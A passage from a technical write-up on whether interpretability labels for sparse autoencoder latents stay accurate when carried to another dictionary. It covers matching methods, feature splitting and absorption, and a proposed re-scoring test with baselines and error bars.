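Co-activation matters most for testing labels, because detection and fuzzing measure how well a label predicts where a latent fires. If two latents fire on exactly the same tokens, a label gets the same score on both for the same test texts, whatever the latents do to the output. A co-activation just below 1 is weaker evidence that the scores will match, because the formula gives strong activations most of the weight. Suppose one latent fires at strength 10 on ten tokens, and another fires at strength 10 on the same ten tokens and at strength 1 on fifty more. Their co-activation is 0.98, but the second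 latent fires on six times as many tokens. A test that samples active texts evenly across the range of strengths could give one label very different scores on the two. It therefore helps to check what share of their active tokens the two latents have in common.

### When direction and activation disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely, even when the latents reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. They construct one example of each kind of disagreement.

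Suppose the activation vector always points in the same direction and only its length varies. Two latents can share this direction, with one firing when the length is at most 2 and the other when it is greater. Their decoder similarity is 1 but their co-activation is 0, so a label that fits one would miss every token on which the other fires.

Suppose the activation vector is always an equal mix of two perpendicular directions, and two latents each supply one of them. Both latents fire on every token at the same strength, so their co-activation is 1 although their decoder similarity is 0. Any label would fit both equally well, but a search by decoder direction would never pair them.

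Real latents with similar decoder directions usually fire together. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, similarity in direction was closely related to similarity in firing, with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

Still, latents matched by direction often fail a stricter test, which is whether removing each one changes the model's output in a similar way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched latents by decoder direction across differently seeded SAEs for the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, then removed each latent and its match separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes in output was at most half the size of the change from removing the first latent. Between 12% and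 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

A formula for what the latents add at their own layer helps to explain the failures. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the co-activation and $r$ the overall strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

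$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

For equally strong latents ($r = 1$), this error stays within Li's limit of 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. A pair with 0.9 on both similarities has an error of 0.38 and fails. Predictions from this formula were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting, versus up to 3.4% for a rule using only the encoder and decoder directions. Li also wanted to know whether latents that pass keep their names in the other SAE, but too few latents could be named from the available object annotations to tell.

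### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matches

The simplest matching rule, nearest neighbour, pairs each source latent with the most similar target latent, so several source latents can share a target. One-to-one assignment uses each target latent at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose two source latents and two target latents have these similarities:

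| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Source B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with X. One-to-one assignment pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total similarity of 1.65, because the reverse pairing totals only 1.00. The experimenter would then test A's label on Y, although X is more similar to A.

This rarely happens between dictionaries of equal width. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules produced almost the same sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the widths differ, one-to-one assignment leaves some latents unmatched. If one dictionary has 16,384 latents and the other 65,536, at least three quarters of the wider one's latents have no match. Nearest neighbour therefore seems a better default for testing labels, since two old labels can both fit the same target latent.

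Either rule always returns a match, even if no target latent is similar, so the experimenter also needs a minimum similarity and a way to spot ambiguous matches. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a strict version of one-to-one matching. They link every pair above a similarity threshold and keep a pair only if neither latent has any other link. Disagreement between Paulo and Belrose's encoder and decoder matchings is also a warning sign, because both similarities are usually low when the two matchings give different partners.

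### Dividing a latent among several counterparts

Suvorikova and colleagues use a transport plan, which can divide one latent among several counterparts. They give each latent a mass, its mean squared activation as a share of the dictionary's total. Source latent $j$ has mass $a_j$ and target latent $k$ has mass $b_k$. The plan sends an amount $P_{jk}$ from $j$ to $k$, and it has to use up every source latent and fill every target latent:

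$$\sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k$$

Each unit of mass moved from $j$ to $k$ adds $2(1 - \rho(j,k))$ to the plan's total, so moving mass between latents that fire together adds little. An algorithm finds the plan $P$ that minimizes this total plus a small penalty that spreads the mass more evenly. The share of $j$'s mass that goes to $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$, and the share of $k$'s mass that comes from $j$ is $P_{jk}/b_k$.

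These two shares can be very different. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with only 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a small language model trained on children's stories. Latent 21 of one SAE and latent 13 of another both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of latent 21's mass went to latent 13, but this was only 54.76% of latent 13's mass. The rest of latent 13's mass came from other latents, so latent 21's label could be too narrow for it.

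The label could also fit perfectly. The two shares imply that latent 13 has about 1.8 times the mass of latent 21. Mass depends on squared activations, so latent 13 would have that much more mass if it fired on the same tokens as latent 21 but about a third more strongly. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the shares do not show that two latents mean the same thing.

The shares also depend on the texts. For the same SAEs, the shares differed significantly between stories about families and stories about animals in 91 of 120 tests. A match from one corpus may therefore not predict a label's score on another well.

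Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use optimal transport to measure the distance between two latents. They take the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly and compute how far the model's internal states on one set of tokens would have to move to coincide with those on the other. They match each latent to its nearest neighbour by this distance. They designed the method for comparing different layers, and it doesn't require the latents to fire on the same tokens. That could be a drawback for testing labels, because two latents that divide a concept between them might look close even if they never fire together.

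### How a concept splits

If a narrow dictionary has a latent that fires on tokens starting with the letter L, a wider dictionary may have separate latents for uppercase and lowercase. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports such a pair in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, where latent 7657 fires on "L" and latent 7112 on "l". For latent 7657, the label "tokens starting with L, in either case" has high recall because it fits everything the latent fires on, but low precision because it also fits all the lowercase tokens on which the latent does not fire.

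In Suvorikova and colleagues' simplified model of splitting, the narrower latents keep the original latent's decoder direction, and each one's co-activation with the original is the square root of its share of the original's mass. If one narrower latent covers uppercase tokens, with 36% of the mass, and another covers lowercase tokens, with 64%, their co-activations with the original are 0.6 and 0.8. Both decoder cosines are 1, so both latents would look like perfect matches if compared by decoder similarity alone.

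One fair way to test the old label is to count a token as active if any of the narrower latents fires. Li did something similar for effects on the output, adding latents one at a time, up to a maximum of eight, to reproduce the original latent's contribution as closely as possible.

Leask and colleagues describe a more complicated case, in which a larger dictionary combines concepts that a smaller one represents separately. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with one of each. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with a single latent. The small SAE's label "blue" would then partly fit three latents in the larger SAE, each of which would also partly fit a label for a shape. Leask and colleagues found latents in larger GPT-2 SAEs that resembled several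 latents in a smaller one.

### How one latent absorbs another's concept

Absorption leaves a gap in a general latent. Chanin and colleagues explain it with the word "short", which starts with S:

1. On the token "short", the model's activation vector contains one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word itself.
2. An SAE with a latent for each concept has to use both latents on this token.
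3. Training favours using fewer latents. The latent for "short" can add both directions on its own, with an equally good reconstruction.
4. The latent for "starts with S" then stays silent on "short", although it still fires on most other words that start with S.

Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect in a toy model with four concepts and four latents. The SAE learned each concept perfectly when the concepts occurred independently. But when a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped firing wherever the specific concept's latent fired.

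They then found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the concept. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, more often in wider and sparser ones.

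*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives splitting and absorption from the training objective. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active. A separate latent for "short" would break this rule if the latent for "starts with S" fired on every S word. An SAE's "starts with S" latent can therefore fail to fire on "short" even if the language model represents the two concepts separately.

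Peng and colleagues argue that general latents return in large enough dictionaries. They studied SAEs for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the inputs starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still fired on all the "ah" inputs but on only 24% to 39% of the inputs for each of the other three prefixes, which had their own latents. In much larger dictionaries, a latent for all inputs starting with "a" reappeared. A label could therefore fail on a medium-sized dictionary and fit again on a larger one. The drop in firing at medium sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more latents per input, so tight sparsity may have been the main cause.

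Absorption can mislead a search by decoder direction in two ways. In Suvorikova and colleagues' simplified model, the general latent has the same direction with and without absorption, so the decoder cosine is 1 and doesn't reveal the gap in its activations. Co-activation does fall, to 0.9 if "short" accounts for 19% of the original latent's mass. The specific latent fires on the same tokens as before, so its old label still fits perfectly, but its direction now includes part of the general concept. If the two parts are equally strong, the decoder cosine is 0.71, and a slightly stronger general part would put the pair below the common threshold of 0.7. The shift is probably small for latent 1085, whose direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with "starts with S".

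### Four possible outcomes

A search for a label's target latent can end in four ways. The last column follows from how the scores work and has not been measured for carried-over labels.

| Outcome | Example | Expected result for the old label |
|---|---|---|
| One match | Latents for percent signs in both of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs | A score close to the one on the source latent |
| Several narrower matches | "Starts with L" becomes an uppercase and a lowercase latent | High recall and low precision on each latent, and a better fit to the group |
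| Partial match | "Starts with S" no longer covers "short" | A good score overall, with consistent errors on a few words |
| No match | A latent for "make sure" has no counterpart in a smaller SAE | A score near chance on the nearest latent, whatever the label's quality |

When the target dictionary is narrower than the source, several source latents can merge into one target latent, the reverse of feature splitting. For example, a label for uppercase L has high precision but low recall on a latent that covers both uppercase and lowercase L.

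### How often the search fails

The share of latents with a match varies widely between studies.

| Study | Comparison | Requirement | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Pythia 160M, 32,000 latents | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 seeds, GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | About 75% on average |
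| Leask and colleagues | Equal widths, GPT-2 | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
| Leask and colleagues | From 1,536 to 768 latents, GPT-2 | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 57% |
| Peng and colleagues | From 4,096 latents to every larger size up to 131,072, two embedding models | One-to-one, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 69% and 73% |

The results vary partly because Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree, and partly because the SAEs differ. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds in smaller dictionaries, after longer training, and in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Leask and colleagues' SAEs were ReLU models with a sparsity penalty, and many were small, which may explain their 94%.

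Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, a split that averages don't show. Trying more seeds helps only a little in finding a match for the rare ones. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from nine seeds and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight.

The usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 does not suit every SAE. Leask and colleagues checked it by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. In GPT-2, latents whose highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, which suggests that they contained new information. Those above 0.7 tended to make it worse by duplicating information the smaller SAE already had. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE were new, including the one for "make sure",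 whose nearest neighbours had a similarity of about 0.3. For Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the right threshold was about 0.4, so using 0.7 would have rejected many usable matches.

Whether the new dictionary is wider or narrower than the old one also matters. In Peng and colleagues' results for Google's embedding model, 73% of the 4,096 latents in a small SAE had a match in every larger one, so most of the old labels could be tested on a matching latent. But these matches cover only about 2,970 of the 131,072 latents in the largest dictionary, or 2.3%, and the rest would need new labels.

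Latents without a match differ systematically from those with one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and that their labels had lower detection scores. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with an accuracy of 0.88. An experiment that re-scores only the labels of well-matched latents will therefore mostly test the easier labels. Its average score should be reported with the share of labels that had no match, because the average alone would make reusing labels look safer than it is.

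### Choosing the match without using the label's score

Scoring the old label on many target latents and keeping the best result inflates the score. Suppose the label fits none of the latents and the scorer's answers are effectively coin flips. With 100 active and 100 silent texts, balanced accuracy then varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.035. The best of 20 such scores would be about 0.57 on average, and the best of 16,000 about 0.64.

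The shortcut also changes what the experiment tests. A search by score tests whether an old label fits any latent in the target dictionary, rather than whether it fits the counterpart of its source latent. A vague label such as "punctuation marks" could easily fit some latent there, even if the source latent's real counterpart fires only on semicolons in computer code.

The experimenter should therefore choose the match by co-activation or another measure that does not involve the label, fix that choice, and only then score the label on other texts. Separate texts matter even when the measure is co-activation, because a rare latent may fire only a few times in a sample, and the candidate with the highest co-activation may rank first by chance. If the same texts also supply the test examples, the source and target latents will seem to agree more than they do.

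Several of the matching studies separate selection from measurement. Li computed predictions on 500 images, measured the outcomes on 500 others, and repeated the measurement on 500 fresh ones. Suvorikova and colleagues used half of the documents to pick individual latents to study and the other half to estimate those latents' contributions. Peng and colleagues had to select by score because they wanted the latent that best detected a known concept. They chose the latent and its activation threshold on one set of inputs and reported the F1 score on another. The same split would remove the inflation from a search for the best-fitting latent, but the search still wouldn't show whether the label fits the source latent's counterpart. For language models, the split should be between whole documents, because passages from one document often repeat the same names and phrases.

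## Designing and running the re-scoring test

Once a source latent has a match in the target dictionary, the experimenter can score its old label on that match, but that score alone would be hard to interpret. If the label gets 0.70, it may have scored much higher on the source latent, it may have scored just as low there, or 0.70 may be the highest score any label can get on this target latent. The experimenter needs a few more scores to tell these cases apart.

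### The procedure

1. Choose the corpus, the text length, the scorer and its prompt, and keep them the same for every score.
2. Divide the documents into three groups: one for matching latents, one for writing fresh labels and one for scoring.
3. Run the language model over the documents and feed its activation vectors to both SAEs, so that every token has activations from both dictionaries.
4. Match the latents on the first group of documents, without looking at any label's score, and fix the matches.
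5. Write a fresh label for each target latent from the second group, with the pipeline that wrote the old label.
6. On the third group, compute the four scores below by both detection and fuzzing, with random and with hard negatives.

| Label | Tested on | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| Carried-over label | Source latent | Shows whether the label was accurate to begin with |
| Carried-over label | Target latent | Shows how well the label works in the new dictionary |
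| Fresh label | Target latent | Shows how well the pipeline can describe this latent |
| Label of an unrelated latent | Target latent | Shows what a wrong label would get |

A reasonable default is 100 active and 100 silent texts per latent, the numbers Paulo and colleagues used, with ten of the active texts taken from each tenth of the latent's activation range.

Context length can change which latents are available to test. In Paulo and colleagues' dictionary of 131,000 latents, the share that never fired fell from 15% to 5% when the context grew from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used to train the SAE. They also discarded activations on the special token that opens each text, after learning that the Gemma SAEs were not trained on it. If only one of the two dictionaries was trained on that token, keeping it would add differences unrelated to the labels.

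Suvorikova and colleagues also run both SAEs on identical token positions, and they flag a sample as invalid if a latent they are comparing never fires in it. A re-scoring test needs a similar rule, because a latent that fires in only a handful of texts can't get a meaningful score.

Scoring the old label on its source latent is useful even if the label comes with a published score, because that score probably came from other texts and another scorer. The label may also describe only part of what the latent does. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that, in a manual check of Neuronpedia labels, 92% at least partly described the texts that activated the latent most strongly. But among sentences where the latent fired on the English and Russian versions and not on another version, only 58% contained the concept in the label. In the rest, the latent had been firing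 on something the label left out.

With detection, the experimenter can ask the scorer once whether each text fits the old label, instead of once per latent, and compare the answers with the activations of both latents. This works because the scorer sees only the label and the text, so its answer does not depend on which latent the experimenter is testing. Fuzzing needs separate prompts for each latent, because the marks in the texts come from that latent's activations.

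### The reuse gap

For a target latent $k$, let $S(\text{label}, k)$ be a label's score on $k$. The reuse gap is

$$\text{reuse gap} = S(\text{fresh label}, k) - S(\text{carried-over label}, k)$$

with the same texts for both labels. A gap near zero means that a new label from the same pipeline would be no improvement.

If the old label scores lower on the target latent than on its source latent, the label may fit the target poorly, or the target may be harder to describe. Scoring a fresh label on the target latent helps distinguish these cases, which a fixed pass mark cannot do. Suppose the old label scores 0.90 on the source latent and 0.70 on the target latent. If a fresh label for the target latent scores 0.71, the target is harder to describe, and replacing the old label would gain almost nothing. If the fresh label scores 0.90, the old label has lost much of its accuracy.

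A small gap between the two labels' scores is encouraging only if the fresh label scores well. If the fresh label scores 0.55 and the old one 0.54, neither is very useful.

The fresh label's score is also not an upper limit, since the pipeline may have written a poor label. Paulo and colleagues give two examples in which labels for the same latent differ only because the explainer saw different texts. One latent fires on words such as "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". A label written from its strongest activations covered only the idea of a buffer and had a detection score of 0.74, while one written from the whole range scored 0.93. For a latent about food and leftovers, the label from the strongest activations scored 0.89, while the one from the whole range vaguely described prepositions and articles and scored 0.54. If the old labels came from one sampling method and the fresh labels from the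 other, the reuse gap would be 0.19 for the first latent and −0.35 for the second, even with the same dictionary.

This is why step 5 requires the original pipeline. Where that is no longer available, the experimenter can write a new label for the source latent $j$ as well and subtract the improvement that the new pipeline brings there:

$$\big[S(\text{fresh}_k, k) - S(\text{old}, k)\big] - \big[S(\text{fresh}_j, j) - S(\text{old}, j)\big]$$

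Suppose the reuse gap is 0.10, and the new pipeline also beats the old label by 0.08 on the source latent. Then only 0.02 of the gap comes from changing the dictionary. The full 0.10 still matters to someone deciding whether to replace the label, but attributing all of it to the new SAE would be wrong.

### Texts on which the two latents disagree

Because both dictionaries have activations for every text, the experimenter can sort the texts into four groups.

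| | Target latent fires | Target latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Source latent fires | An accurate old label still fits | The scorer probably accepts the text wrongly |
| Source latent is silent | The scorer probably misses the text | An accurate old label still gives the right answer |

Texts where only the source latent fires make good hard negatives for this test because they resemble what the old label describes. Unlike texts drawn from the target latent's neighbours, they also do not depend on how crowded the target dictionary is. Texts where only the target latent fires show what the old label leaves out. Both groups may be rare, so the experimenter has to search for them, and has to report the scorer's answers for each group separately. Adding them to an ordinary sample without reweighting would make the old label look worse than it is.

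The sorting also gives a forecast of the old label's detection score before the scorer reads a single text from the target latent. Let $u$ be the share of the target latent's active texts on which the source latent also fires. Let $t$ be the share of the source latent's active texts that the scorer accepts, and $f$ the share it accepts of the texts where the source latent is silent. The scorer should then accept roughly

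$$u\,t + (1 - u)\,f$$

of the target latent's active texts. If it accepts many more, the old label was probably too broad for its source latent and happens to suit the target latent better. The forecast assumes that texts where only the target latent fires are no more tempting to the scorer than other texts where the source latent is silent.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) shows how much errors on texts where a latent is silent can matter. The experiment used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of copying its activations. The researchers replaced latents' true activations with ones predicted from their labels and measured how well the language model still worked. Without a correction to the distribution of predicted activations, the labels were too imprecise to replace even 20% of the latents while preserving the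 model's performance. The correction helped a good deal, but the model still performed no better than when the layer's entire output was replaced with zeros. The paper attributes this mainly to labels that were not specific enough, which led to predictions that latents would fire where they were actually silent.

### What a wrong label scores

Paulo and colleagues measured two baselines that a real label should beat. They scored random labels, and they ran the whole pipeline on a TopK SAE with random weights. The table gives median scores, with the interquartile range in brackets.

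| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Labels for an untrained SAE | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Labels for a trained SAE | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

A quarter of the random labels had a detection score of at least 0.58, and a quarter of the real ones scored no more than 0.63. A carried-over label that scores 0.60 could therefore be a weak but correct description or a wrong one that scored well by chance. Average scores over many latents distinguish real labels from random ones much better.

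The re-scoring test should include its own random-label baseline, because the baseline score can depend on the texts. If most of a target latent's active texts are computer code and most of its silent texts are news, any label that mentions code would score well, even if it belonged to a different latent. Shuffling the carried-over labels among the target latents would reveal this. A stricter control uses the label of a close neighbour of the source latent. If that label scores as well as the carried-over one, the test cannot distinguish similar labels, and a small reuse gap means little.

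### High scores from random networks

A trained SAE can get high scores even if the language model underneath has learned nothing, although an untrained SAE gets low scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights, some of which kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input). For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 latents.

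The fuzzing scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models. Only one control scored near chance throughout. It fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input every time.

One possible explanation is that a random transformer still represents a given word fairly consistently, so an SAE can learn latents that fire on particular words, and these are easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models concentrated on fewer distinct tokens than latents from trained models. Latents became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random ones.

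Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used SAEs with about 74,000 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 random latents per SAE and scored each label on 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 random texts that did not. With BatchTopK and an L0 of 160, mean label accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for an SAE whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. In a third SAE, whose encoder directions were fixed at random values, about 30% of latents still had a label that scored above 0.7.

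The 0.88 is less surprising than it seems because each decoder direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, and the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, was trained without constraint. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the labelling experiment only once. Their negative examples were random texts on which the latent was silent, which may have been too easy, and hard negatives might have shown a larger difference between the two SAEs.

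Still, both studies limit what we can conclude from a high score in a re-scoring test. A label that scores 0.90 on the target latent predicts when that latent fires, but this doesn't show that the language model uses the concept in the label, or that the target latent has the same role in the model's computation as the source latent. Nor does a high score in the source dictionary mean that the latent will have a counterpart in another dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found high detection scores for SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, although the latents did not recur from one seed to another.

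This problem affects the reuse gap less than the raw score. Both labels are scored on the same latent, so if that latent is easy to describe because it fires on a single word, both scores rise.

### A worked example

Suppose a latent in one dictionary fires on citations of court cases, and a latent in another dictionary fires only on citations of US Supreme Court cases. The hard negatives for the Supreme Court latent include citations of cases from other courts, while those for the general latent include other references, such as citations of laws.

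| Target latent | Label | Active texts accepted | Random negatives rejected | Hard negatives rejected | Score with random negatives | Score with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court citations | Old: "citations of court cases" | 90% | 92% | 15% | 0.91 | 0.525 |
| Supreme Court citations | Fresh | 86% | 98% | 82% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| All court citations | Old: "citations of US Supreme Court cases" | 30% | 97% | 95% | 0.635 | 0.625 |
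| All court citations | Fresh | 88% | 94% | 80% | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When the target latent is the narrower of the two, the old label scores 0.91 against random negatives, with a reuse gap of only 0.01. With hard negatives, the score falls to 0.525, barely above guessing, and the gap grows to 0.315. The label covers nearly everything that makes the target latent fire, but it also covers citations of other courts, which rarely appear among random texts.

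A drop of this size is plausible. In EleutherAI's early test with hard negatives, detection scores fell from above 0.80 to about chance, although overlap between neighbouring latents may account for part of that drop.

When the target latent is the broader one, the old label misses 70% of the active texts. The score is low even with random negatives, at 0.635, and hard negatives barely change it. This result was predictable from the previous dictionary. If the scorer accepted 93% of the source latent's active texts and 3% of the texts on which it did not fire, and the source latent fired on 30% of the target latent's active texts, then the scorer should accept 0.30 × 0.93 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.30 of the target latent's active texts.

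Here the choice of active texts matters more. Suppose the general latent fires most strongly on Supreme Court citations. If the test used only the latent's strongest activations, the scorer might accept 85% of the active texts. The old label's score would then rise to 0.91, hiding the failure.

Reuse therefore fails differently in each direction. A label that is too broad for its new latent produces false positives, which only hard negatives reliably reveal. If the label is too narrow, it produces misses, and these show up with any negatives as long as the active texts cover the full range of activation strengths. Both old labels would have passed a test with random negatives and a pass mark of 0.60.

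### From scores to a verdict

The four scores together suggest what to do with a label. In this table, "good" means clearly better than a shuffled label. How large the difference must be depends on the number of texts and on repeated runs.

| Old label on source latent | Old label on target latent | Fresh label on target latent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | As good as the fresh label, also with hard negatives | Good | Keep |
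| Good | Accepts most active texts, but also most hard negatives | Good | Narrow |
| Good | Misses many active texts, rejects nearly all silent ones | Good | Broaden |
| Poor | Poor | Good | Rewrite |
| Good | No better than a shuffled label | Good | Rematch |

To narrow a label, the experimenter can give the explainer contrasting texts, some on which both latents fire and some on which only the source latent fires. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* similarly recommends using contrasting examples from closely related latents to make labels more specific. Broadening a label requires texts on which only the target latent fires.

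A latent that has gone through the full test already has a fresh label, and using it is often the simplest remedy. Narrowing or broadening the old label is more useful when the experimenter tests a sample of latents to decide how to treat a whole dictionary. For example, if most failures in the sample are false positives, prompting the explainer to narrow the old labels might repair the rest of the dictionary. Nobody has tested whether labels edited this way do as well as fresh ones.

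If the verdict is "rematch", the next step is to check how often the two latents fire together. If they rarely do, the match was probably wrong, and the label may belong to another latent or to a group of them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives a reason to try groups. The paper compares SAEs from different seeds by their attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent influences latents in a later layer. The score for reconstructing one SAE's graph from the other's was 0.22 when each latent had at most one partner in the other SAE, and 0.57 when a latent could correspond to a weighted combination of several. The experiment involved no labels, but it suggests that much of what a single partner misses is spread over several latents.

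A source latent may also have no match in the new SAE. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, trained on Google's embedding model with different seeds. In SAEs with 512 latents, 91.8% of latents had a match in the other SAE, compared with 87.0% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768, although the largest SAEs also used twice as many latents per input. If a source latent has no match, its old label should be retired, whatever it scored on that latent.

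The table leaves out the case where the fresh label also scores no better than a shuffled one. In that case, either the explainer failed or the latent's active texts have nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, which needs no label, can distinguish these explanations if the model used is capable enough. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, little better than guessing.

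### Whether anyone has run the test

Searches of arXiv up to December 2026 found no study that re-scores one SAE's labels on a separately trained SAE with a different width, L0 or seed. One may exist elsewhere, such as in a blog post.

Ognev and colleagues come closest, with their single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each. They scored labels with the FADE framework. Its main measure here is clarity, which is how reliably texts written to fit the label activate the latent, compared with ordinary texts. Among the pairs of a shared label and a model that scored at least 0.9, mean clarity was 0.979. When every label that reached 0.9 in at least one model was scored on all four, the mean fell to 0.850. FADE's three other measures fell as well.

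The drop of 0.129 is not a reuse gap, because the first average includes only pairs that passed the threshold. It would be higher than the second even if the labels suited all four models equally well and the scores differed only by chance. Ognev and colleagues wrote separate labels for each model, which could serve as fresh labels, but they report average scores only for the labels that passed the threshold. Labels that are too narrow can also score well on clarity. For example, a label that mentions only the Supreme Court would score well for a latent that responds to all court citations, because texts about the Supreme Court would activate it.

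The results still give some idea of how widely a good label holds. When each shared label was scored on each of the four models, 10.6% of the label-model pairs passed the threshold, and 17.2% of the labels passed in at least one model. If both figures refer to the same latents, labels that passed in at least one model passed in about 2.5 of the four on average. The conditions were favourable, because training pushed each latent towards the same role in every model.

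*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) transfers labels from a Gemma Scope dictionary to models that have no SAE. It fits a linear map from the dictionary's activations to the other model's, then uses the map to translate each labelled latent into a direction in that model. To test the map, the paper ranks texts by how strongly they activate the latent and compares this with a ranking by similarity to the translated direction. The best type of map gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, averaged over 100 latents for each layer tested. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was only 0.36 to 0.49, though guessing would have given 0.046. Neither measure uses the label's wording, so the test would not detect a label that was already wrong for the Gemma Scope latent.

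In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) convert an SAE's weights for use on a different model. They do this with a learned linear map, plus a constant shift, between the internal states of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Each latent keeps its number, so it is clear which latent its old label should be scored on. They tested reconstruction, classification and steering, but did not test the labels. In GPT-2, latents that responded to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while some that responded to subject matter transferred well and others badly. Labels about grammar and punctuation may therefore be safer to reuse than labels about topics, at least between models of different sizes.

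Paulo and Belrose already have most of what the test requires for SAEs that differ only in their seed. They wrote labels for all the latents of two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, scored them by detection on 100 active and 100 silent texts, and compared the scores of 5,000 matched pairs. Most pairs with low similarity either had low scores or a clearly higher score in one SAE than in the other. But they scored each label only on the latent it was written for. Scoring it on the matched latent in the other SAE as well would have given the reuse gap for 5,000 pairs.

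## Telling a change of meaning from measurement noise

If a carried-over label scores 0.70 on the target latent and a fresh label scores 0.76, the fresh label may describe the latent better, or the scorer may have been given easier texts or answered a few differently. The experimenter needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce before attributing the gap to the new dictionary.

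### How far off a single score can be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the experimenter could have used. If the scorer is right on a share $p$ of $n$ texts, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With equal numbers of active and silent texts, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy, so the formula works for detection and fuzzing. An accuracy of 0.75 on 200 texts has a standard error of 0.031. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.69 to 0.81.

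The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times that of a single score, or 0.043. Two runs for the same label and latent, each with its own 200 texts, can therefore differ by about 0.085 by chance. The gap of 0.06 between 0.70 and 0.76 would be well within that range.

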